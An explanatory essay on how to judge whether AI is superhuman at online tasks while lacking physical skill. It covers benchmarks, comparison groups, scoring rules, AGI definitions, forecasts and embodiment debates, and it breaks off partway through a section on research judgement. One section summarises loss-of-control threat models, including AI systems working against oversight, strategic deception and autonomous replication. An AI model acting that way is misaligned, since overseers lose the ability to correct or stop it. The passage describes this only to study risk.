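# Judging AI superhuman at online tasks without superhuman physical ability

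## What is being judged when software is called superhuman?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs that task better than people do. The first clear cases were in board games. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives today's best chess engines a rating of about 3700, compared with 2837 for the best human player. General-purpose AI is harder to classify. By late 2026 the leading language models, which learn from text and now also write code and operate computers, were solving research problems in mathematics. Yet in the simulated test in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), no model could reliably load a dishwasher, and only five dishes reached the rack in 90 attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)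 calls such uneven abilities "jagged".

Calling software "superhuman" compares it with people but leaves most of the comparison undefined. More testing alone can't show whether a system is superhuman if it outperforms people at online tasks but not physical ones. Someone first has to decide which tasks count, which people the system is compared with, what resources each side may use, and how to combine the separate results into one verdict.

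### Tasks, people and resources

The choice of tasks matters most when a test is used to predict how well someone or something will do a job. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), which calls "super-human performance" a vague term, gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that did as well as people or better on the American bar exam. The score did not show that GPT-4 could practise law. A bar exam predicts a person's legal ability because people with the skills it tests tend to have other skills it leaves out, which software may lack. Loading a dishwasher is an extreme example of an untested skill, since people take for granted that a mathematician can do it.

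Superhuman ability is also hard to measure in some tasks. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim points out that competition and checkable proofs can reveal ability beyond the human level, but that many domains offer neither. Household chores don't have this problem, since it is easy to check whether a dish has been put in the rack.

Whether software counts as superhuman also depends on which people it is compared with. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. That puts it above 99% of humanity, since very few people are radiologists, and above perhaps three quarters of radiologists, based on a sample of four. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference in Atari video games, a long-standing test for learning programs. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports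 that the usual "human baseline" for these games is a beginner's score. If that score is 100%, the median human world record is about 4,400%. A program called Rainbow, with a median of 200%, was superhuman compared with the beginner but far below the record holders.

Claims about robots need the same care. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a series of tasks with a robot dog. The teams consisted of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts, so the result doesn't show how the model would compare with professional robot-dog programmers.

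The right comparison group depends on the question. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers do not hire people at random for most jobs, which makes skilled workers the natural comparison for economic questions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, because they want to know whether a system has the ordinary range of human cognitive abilities. A system could beat 99% of that sample and still lose to every specialist. A stricter standard is more useful for questions about extreme risk. It counts a system as superhuman on a task if the system outperforms a named group, usually the best experts, within stated limits on time, cost and tools.

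Limits on attempts and spending can alone decide whether software outperforms people. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores about 64%. But *Superhuman isn't well specified* notes that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

The number of attempts also complicates measuring human performance. For *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch AI gathered around forty strong mathematicians and students in 2025, split them into eight teams, and gave them four and a half hours, internet access and 23 hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team (19%) but fewer than the eight teams combined (about 35%, counting every problem that any team solved). The combined figure gives humans up to eight tries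 at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI put the fair human figure at roughly 20–30%, so it could not say whether the model or the humans did better. Newer models perform far better than o4-mini, but the ambiguity about attempts remains.

Removing time pressure can also make a machine look more capable than it would be in practice. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) paused its simulator while language models decided on a robot's next movement, because the models would otherwise have reacted too slowly to control anything. Pausing is a sensible way to find the upper limit of a skill, but a real robot would fall over while waiting for the model's decision.

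A commenter on Todd's essay notes that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with algebra software. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tools as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important difference between the human test and the AI's. Without those details, a claim of superhuman performance is hard to interpret.

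### Turning many results into one verdict

Suppose a test has $n$ tasks. For each task $i$, let $s_i$ be the system's score and $h_i$ the comparison group's score, with both sides working under the same limits. At least three rules could turn these scores into a verdict:

- Better on every task: $s_i > h_i$ for all $i$.
- Better on a weighted share of the tasks: give each task a weight $w_i$, with all the weights summing to 1. Add up the weights of the tasks on which $s_i > h_i$, and require the total to reach a threshold $\theta$, such as 0.9.
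- Better on average: rescale each score to $z_i = (s_i - r_i)/(h_i - r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the score from acting at random, so that 0 means chance and 1 means the group's level. Require the mean of the $z_i$ to exceed 1.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the rules disagree. Agent A scores 500% of the human level on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the remaining eight. Agent B scores 150% on all twenty. The last row of the table, which is not part of the paper's example, leaves out the eight tasks on which A scores 0%.

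| | Tasks won | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, 20 tasks | 60% | 0% | 240% |
| Agent B, 20 tasks | 100% | 150% | 150% |
| Agent A, 12 tasks | 100% | 200% | 400% |

A is better on average, but only B passes the every-task rule. With equal weights, A wins a 0.6 share, which meets a threshold of one half but not one of 0.9. Now suppose the eight tasks on which A scores zero are the ones that need hands. Someone who leaves physical tasks out of the set, or gives them no weight, will find A superhuman by all three rules, while someone who keeps them in will find that A fails the every-task rule. The two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call A superhuman.

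Real systems behave like agent A. Among the four Atari programs that Puigdomènech and colleagues compared, MuZero had the highest mean and median scores, but at the 5th percentile, among its worst games, it scored only 0.03% of the human level. Agent57 scored 116.67% at the same percentile and was the only program to pass the human baseline on all 57 games. A high average can also obscure failures in the robot test by Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra leads that test with a mean of 71.0 out of 100, although the test includes a laundry task that no model completed.

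The every-task rule, $s_i > h_i$ for all $i$, cannot be met if the set includes a task that people can already do perfectly. *Relative ability*, a reference article on levels of machine skill, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which people can learn to play perfectly, so perfect play there is not superhuman. The rule would have to accept ties on such tasks. The article also reserves "superhuman" for a system that always wins, while allowing that a player much stronger than any human can still have strange weak spots. Applying the rule therefore also requires deciding whether a high average is enough, because each $s_i$ usually averages over many attempts and can be high even if the system occasionally makes a blunder that no expert would make.

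The verdict should also apply to a single system. Epoch AI's survey of autonomous robots scores whichever robot does best at each task, which is a good way to find out what robotics as a field can do. But a group of specialized machines may pass a test together even if none of them could pass it alone.

### What "physical ability" runs together

An online task is one that a person could complete from anywhere with a computer and a network connection, such as proving a theorem or breaking into a server. Success at a physical task depends on moving, handling or sensing objects at a particular place. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that evaluates AI models, makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, and mentions that general-purpose robotics might follow.

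A single activity can include both online and physical tasks. For one of its tasks, Artificial Analysis asked for a checkmate in one move on a real-looking board. Finding the move is an online task, while placing the piece on the right square with a robot hand is a physical one. Teleoperation, which means controlling a robot remotely through cameras and a network link, seems to meet both definitions. It is better to count it as physical, because success still depends on what happens to the objects at the robot's end.

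"Physical ability" covers at least three things. The first is knowledge of the physical world, for instance that a full kettle will spill if it tips. The second is control of a body, which usually means closed-loop control, the continuous correction of a movement in response to sensor readings. The third is having a body or some other means of acting on objects. Burnell and colleagues separate knowledge from control in their list of cognitive abilities. They put intuitive physics under memory and motor control under the production of outputs, and they note that producing an action well can be at least partly separate from deciding which action to produce.

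A system may know how to do a physical task without being able to do it. A language model can explain how to stack plates and then fail to close a gripper on one. Skill at controlling a robot is also hard to credit to the model alone. Berman and colleagues found that a model's robotics score depended as much on the robot's body and how the model commanded it as on the model itself. Models that mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves could complete navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller.

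Unlike the other two, a body can simply be bought. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. By the fifth try, it had painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The day before, the model would have counted as a digital-only system, one with no machinery under its direct control. The label "digital-only" describes a system's connections and is weak evidence about its skill. A digital-only system may also act in the physical world through an intermediary, meaning a person, company or connected machine that does the physical work for it.

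### Agents, policies, threats and control

A language model by itself only produces output. A language model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model receives a goal and writes a first step, such as a command or a mouse click. The program carries out that step and returns the result, and the model then writes the next step. Bengio and colleagues list memory, a computer interface and web browsers among an agent's usual tools.

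A robot policy turns sensor readings or simple instructions into coordinated joint movements. One kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs the movements directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the breakthrough to RT-2, which Google made in 2023 by taking a language model that could also process images and training it to generate robot actions. Many robots pair a language model, which plans, with a policy, which carries out the movements. *LLM robots can't pass butter* calls these the "orchestrator" and the "executor", and predicts that language models will most likely never do the executor's job. Berman and colleagues have given language models that job, with poor but improving results.

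A threat model describes, step by step, how a harm could come about, including who or what causes it and what each step requires. It is useful here because it turns a vague worry about a clever machine into a list of steps, so we can mark the ones that require physical action.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Official definitions vary a little. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 safety report, which covers systems operating outside anyone's control where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence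 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a passive form, in which people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical, and an active form, in which the system works against oversight. It also distinguishes loss of control from misalignment, the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. A misaligned system can stay under control if its safeguards work.

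None of these definitions mentions a body, so a careless verdict on online tasks can be dangerously misread in two ways. People who take "superhuman" to mean able to do anything will expect a system that proves theorems to run a power station or build a factory without help, and their plans for it will overlook every point at which it still needs people. Others may underestimate the system because it is only software. METR's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, yet the briefing still lists biological weapons development, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control among the risks. Uuk and colleagues took from existing threat models eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication, and none of the eight is a motor skill. The lack of a body may still matter a good deal to what a system could do to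 people once it was out of control.

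## Do definitions of general and superhuman AI require physical ability?

Most recent definitions of AGI do not require physical ability. Some exclude physical work, and others cover only "cognitive" or "intellectual" tasks. A few cover everything people do for a living, which includes much physical work, such as lifting, driving and repairing. Definitions of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, differ in the same way.

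### Definitions that leave physical work out

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, includes a table that ranks AI systems by how many people they outperform. At the top level, "superhuman", a system outperforms 100% of humans. The copy of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes general ability as covering a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. It labels a system with superhuman general ability "Artificial Superintelligence", so a system can qualify without any physical ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality.

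*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each one 10% of the total score. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are the parts that move a machine.) A system with no robot could therefore score 100%. If motor skill became an eleventh domain with equal weight, the same system could score at most 10/11, or about 91%.

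Their reason justifies ignoring a flimsy robot hand, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring whether a system can control a good one, since control depends on the software. Their own test doesn't fully exclude physical ability either, because its "speed" domain includes reaction time and how accurately a system moves a mouse pointer, both of which depend partly on motor skills in people.

Burnell and colleagues count motor control as a cognitive ability, but only as a small part of a category for producing outputs, which also includes writing, speech and operating a computer. The simplest scoring method they suggest pools all the tasks in a category, so a system that writes and speaks extremely well could beat the median person in this one even if it could barely close a gripper.

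Several other definitions describe something like a brilliant remote worker. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has the same interfaces as a person working virtually. Such a system has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has used a standard that requires AI to beat top human experts at any task a person can do remotely with a computer. "Any" makes this stricter than Amodei's "most relevant fields". Read literally, it could require skill at operating a robot remotely, if that counts as a remote computer task.

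The most careful wording of this kind comes from a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition covers an architect's drawings but not site visits, and it excludes all of a plumber's work, even invoicing, because plumbing is a primarily physical occupation.

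### Definitions that include physical work or leave the matter open

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. As quoted by METR, his definition covers systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly every phase of "industrial or military operations". Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote the sentence, so a reader could think it is only about thought. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the passage that follows, which gives examples ranging from running a mine or a factory to piloting an airplane.

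Gubrud wanted machines that could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or flying a plane. For the mine, giving instructions to miners would be enough. A pilot has to correct the plane's movement continuously, although the plane supplies the force. Gubrud's definition therefore seems to require some closed-loop control, but it doesn't require the system to have its own body.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention physical ability, so whether it requires any depends on how much valuable work is physical. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A digital-only system that took over all those jobs would fall short of "most" by either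 measure, though only narrowly by wages. Counting tasks instead of jobs could raise the share above half, since a nurse who can't work from home still spends part of the day on records. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that the policy writer Dean Ball had called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least AGI by OpenAI's definition, and that she disagreed.

In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts uses a definition that clearly includes physical tasks. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The only tasks set aside are those in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

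Definitions of superintelligence are often worded broadly too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines it as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) limits even its fullest form of AGI to "roughly all human intellectual tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as performing at the median human level on most "cognitive" tasks, but artificial superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large groups of experts on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity".

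Genewein and colleagues compare ASI to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and the AI system should finish perhaps ten times faster. A group like that could build a wind tunnel or run a clinical trial, so taken literally, the definition would require a digital-only system to match a great deal of physical work. But Genewein and colleagues also describe ASI as more "cognitively capable" than large organizations, and they leave forecasts about robotics out of their report, so they may not have intended the literal reading.

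Behind their definitions is a formal measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which treats a body as nothing special:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $\mu$ is an environment it might act in, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the system can expect to collect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every computable environment. A robot arm is one such environment, with camera images as input and motor commands as output. A system that is clumsy with the arm scores a little lower but can still get a high score overall. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is not computable, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide.

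### Ten tasks, two of them physical

Suppose a system takes a test of ten tasks. It beats the best experts at eight online tasks and loses to them at two physical ones. For the averaging rule, suppose also that on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the experts' level, the system scores 1.5 on each online task and 0.2 on each physical task. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if the two physical tasks carry 60% of the economic weight (30% each) and the eight online tasks carry the other 40% (5% each).

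| Rule for calling the system superhuman | Equal weights | Physical tasks carry 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Better on every task | Fails | Fails |
| Better on at least half, by weight | Passes (80%) | Fails (40%) |
| Better on at least 90%, by weight | Fails (80%) | Fails (40%) |
| Better on average | Passes (1.24) | Fails (0.72) |

Two of the four verdicts change between the columns, even though the system is the same. The 60% figure isn't extreme, since Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can't do from home pay 54% of American wages.

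Let $p$ be the fraction of the total weight given to physical tasks. A system that wins every online task and loses every physical one reaches a threshold $\theta$ only if $1-p\geq\theta$. If the threshold is 90%, the system reaches it only if physical tasks carry at most 10% of the weight. Further progress in mathematics or programming can't change this, because the system already wins those tasks.

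Averaging, by contrast, lets enough extra skill at online tasks make up for any amount of clumsiness. If the system scores $a$ on online tasks and $b$ on physical ones, it passes when $(1-p)a+pb>1$. With $p=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, it passes once $a$ rises above 2.2. Averaging may be acceptable in a summary of test scores, but it would be a bad way to decide whether AI can replace a workforce, because extra proofs don't replace physical work such as washing dishes.

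The definitions above mostly follow one of these patterns. AI Impacts uses the every-task rule, and OpenAI's "most" is a threshold of one half with economic weights. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a 90% threshold within each occupation but gives physical tasks a weight of zero, so our imaginary system would pass if only its eight online tasks counted.

### Does a physical requirement change the forecasts?

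The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions about AGI, and only one involves a robot. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car. The older question, about "weakly general" AI, has no robotic task. Both require a single unified system rather than a bundle of specialized programs.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
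|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a chatbot contest that no longer runs | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a common-sense test about what pronouns refer to, and the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on average in a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
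| Work on a computer | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical skill | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 |
| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

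The later forecasts come from a Metaculus listing and are quite uncertain. The middle half of the probability runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. The wording of the robot question varies slightly between copies. On the exam questions, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, requires only the 90% average, while Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market version, also requires at least 75% in every subject.

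The gap between the two dates, a little over three years, isn't necessarily the extra time that robots need. As the table shows, the question with the robot also has a much harder Turing test and a programming test, and either could account for some of the delay. The gap used to be over six years. It shrank because forecasters moved their date for general AI nearly three years earlier and their date for weakly general AI a few weeks later. They may have become more optimistic about robots, programming, or both, but we can't tell which from the two dates alone.

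The model car test is also less demanding than it first appears. One satisfactory demonstration is enough, and Manifold's full wording sets no time limit. The question can even resolve without a car, based on either a confident and credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of a three-person committee.

A robot that can build a model kit on a workbench may fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. *Physical AI* (2026) requires more of what it calls "physical AGI". Such a system has to act effectively across tasks, environments and robot bodies, and acquire any skill it lacks without being redesigned for the new task.

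Comparing forecasts from different groups makes the effect of the physical requirement look even smaller. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI with no physical component. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047. Both dates are more than fifteen years later than the Metaculus date for a system that needs a robot. The demand to beat top professionals in every occupation, the limit on cost and the choice of forecasters probably affect the dates more than the physical requirement does.

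The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows even more clearly how much wording can affect forecasts. Its 2,778 researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Both questions include physical work and seem to describe nearly the same situation, yet the answers are 69 years apart. A three-year difference between two quite different Metaculus questions is therefore very weak evidence about robots.

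### Does intelligence need a body?

Some philosophers and roboticists would object to most of these definitions, which treat the body as optional. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand situations through bodily skills and needs. People know what a chair is partly because they get tired and sit down. According to Dreyfus, nobody could write this understanding out as facts and rules, since each rule would need further rules about when it applies.

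Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar view from engineering and evolution. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and related papers, he pointed out that evolution took vastly longer to produce animals that move and sense well than to get from those animals to language and reasoning, suggesting that reasoning is fairly easy once those abilities are in place. He concluded that researchers should start with simple but complete robots that cope with the real world, and build up from there.

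The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad based a test on a related argument. He compared a system that knows only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. In the Total Turing Test, which he set out around 1990, a candidate therefore has to do everything people can do with objects and with other people in the real world, and observers must be unable to tell it from a person. Because the test requires physical ability, a digital-only system can't take it.

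These arguments imply a prediction about what machines without bodies will be able to do, and for online tasks it has held up poorly. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. None of this required the systems to have bodies. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned from text by people who do have bodies, and there may be a lot of truth in that. But that would mean a system can get the benefit of a body second-hand. The prediction looks better for physical tasks, where a model that can explain how to stack plates still can't reliably put one in a dishwasher.

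The arguments also include the claim that a machine without a body doesn't really know what it is talking about, however well it performs. We can set this claim aside when deciding whether to call a system superhuman. Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it understood chess. Alan Turing took this approach in the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, and praised the test for drawing a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. Burnell and colleagues also judge what a system accomplishes and stay neutral on how it does so.

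Judging intelligence by performance still leaves open which tasks to test. Someone who agrees with Brooks could fully accept Turing's approach and still insist that a test of general intelligence include the dishwasher task. So the reply defends a claim to be superhuman at online tasks, but it gives no reason to leave physical tasks out of the definition of AGI.

### The case against generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning generality as the standard. They argue that people are specialists too. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving around and handling objects, and humans mistake this range for generality because they can't see their blind spots. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write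 a program that plays far better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

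They then check whether existing definitions are feasible, consistent and assessable. Hassabis has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They call this inconsistent because it is presented as general but focuses on humans and apparently leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. They think OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

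Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. The main measure is how quickly a system learns a new task. Under this definition, a system that can't load a dishwasher today hasn't failed yet, but it would fail if it still couldn't after a reasonable amount of training.

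The complaint about the word "general" seems right, at least against anyone who says AGI will do everything people can and then tests only desk work. But the replacement has the same problem as OpenAI's definition. Someone still has to decide which tasks are important and how much each one counts, and that choice can reverse the verdict, as it did in the ten-task example. Measuring the speed of learning doesn't avoid this, because a system may learn new programming languages in minutes and new hand movements hardly at all.

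The argument that specialized systems will outcompete general ones is less convincing. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The problems people care about are a small fraction of these and are closely related to each other, and skills can carry over between them. For example, a model that has learned to program can use programming to check its mathematics.

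### What a definition can settle

A precise definition lets people agree on whether a system has met a standard and check whether predictions came true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of forecasts with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of the report, asks how anyone will score that forecast. If by the end of 2027 some system could beat every expert at every online task but was still clumsy with physical objects, the forecast would be right under the definition in *Levels of AGI* and wrong under the AI Impacts wording.

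Which tasks should count depends on why someone is asking, so no definition can settle it. An employer thinking about replacing remote staff can ignore physical ability. Someone who wants to know whether AI could keep an economy running without people has to consider it, and might do better with another milestone, such as self-sufficient AI, which requires machines that maintain and copy themselves.

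The label AGI may not help much in judging danger, whether or not its definition requires physical ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an AI system could be a national security concern and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. It recommends basing policy on the specific abilities that create grave risks. Under that approach, a government would not need to decide whether a system that can break into a power grid is "general" before acting.

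## At which online tasks does software already outperform people?

Whether software outperforms people at online tasks depends on the kind of task. By late 2026, AI systems could do some that no person had managed, such as proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. But they failed at most of the freelance projects that researchers gave them, including some that a competent designer would finish in a day.

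### Chess and Go

In 1997, Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov, 3½ to 2½, over six games under normal tournament time limits. Software took another 19 years to beat a top Go player, partly because a player typically has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Each side had two hours of thinking time per game, although AlphaGo ran on a large bank of processors. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

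Winning at one game did not make these programs good at other tasks. Deep Blue could play only chess, and AlphaGo could play only Go. Even within Go, people can exploit a superhuman program's weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat the superhuman program KataGo in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that another program had found by playing against KataGo repeatedly.

General-purpose language models are different, because a single model can write proofs, programs and letters. Skill at one of these is some evidence of skill at the others, but it can be surprisingly weak.

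### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these problems can take experts weeks to solve.

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. That is three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, or six problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model's score as 97.6%. This works out at 40 of the 41 private problems in Epoch AI's revised set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems in total.

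Changes to the private problems explain only a little of the improvement. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 48 problems and removed another seven, leaving 41, so flawed problems may have caused some of the early failures. But even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would still have solved only about a tenth of the rest.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could in principle have helped its models. That can't be the main explanation for high scores, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% without the same access.

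None of these scores comes from a direct contest with people. Eight teams of mathematicians together solved about 35% of their problems in 2025, but they worked on a different FrontierMath set, before Tier 4 came out. The Tier 4 problems come from many branches of mathematics, and a specialist may need weeks to solve one. It is hard to imagine anyone coming close to 40 out of 41 in the time a model takes. It seems safe to call the leading models superhuman at this kind of problem, even though nobody has measured how well people do on Tier 4.

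But a correct answer isn't a proof. A model can sometimes find the right number by spotting a pattern it can't justify, and it would still get full marks on FrontierMath. Open problems are a better test of proof. They also set a very demanding standard, because they compare the model with everyone who has tried the problem, with no time limit.

OpenAI announced two such results about prime numbers together with GPT-6 Astra. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so the average gap between one prime and the next keeps growing. According to the twin prime conjecture, pairs that are only 2 apart nevertheless keep turning up forever. Mathematicians approached this by proving a weaker statement with some larger number $B$ in place of 2:

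$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,(p_{n+1}-p_n)\le B$$

Here $p_n$ is the $n$th prime, and the formula means that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most $B$ apart. Yitang Zhang proved the first statement of this kind in 2013, with $B$ equal to 70 million, and other mathematicians soon lowered it to 246. It stayed there for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Astra then helped lower it to 186. In the other result, on unusually *large* gaps between primes, Astra improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

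AI has also settled a famous mathematics problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that smooth three-dimensional flows under the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, or for an example of one that breaks down. The official wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and the AI proof that Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 gives a breakdown under such a force.

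A proof like this shows that a system has done something the best mathematicians had not, even with decades to try. It doesn't show how the system would do on a random open problem, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list those on which the models made no progress.

### Research judgement

Testing whether someone is good at choosing experiments is harder, since experts often disagree about which ones look promising. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this in *TasteVal* by measuring how well the chosen experiments turned out. They gave language models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model or person only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so weak programming didn't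 hold anyone back.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, over at most 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4–16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

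The main measure is a "compute multiplier":

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

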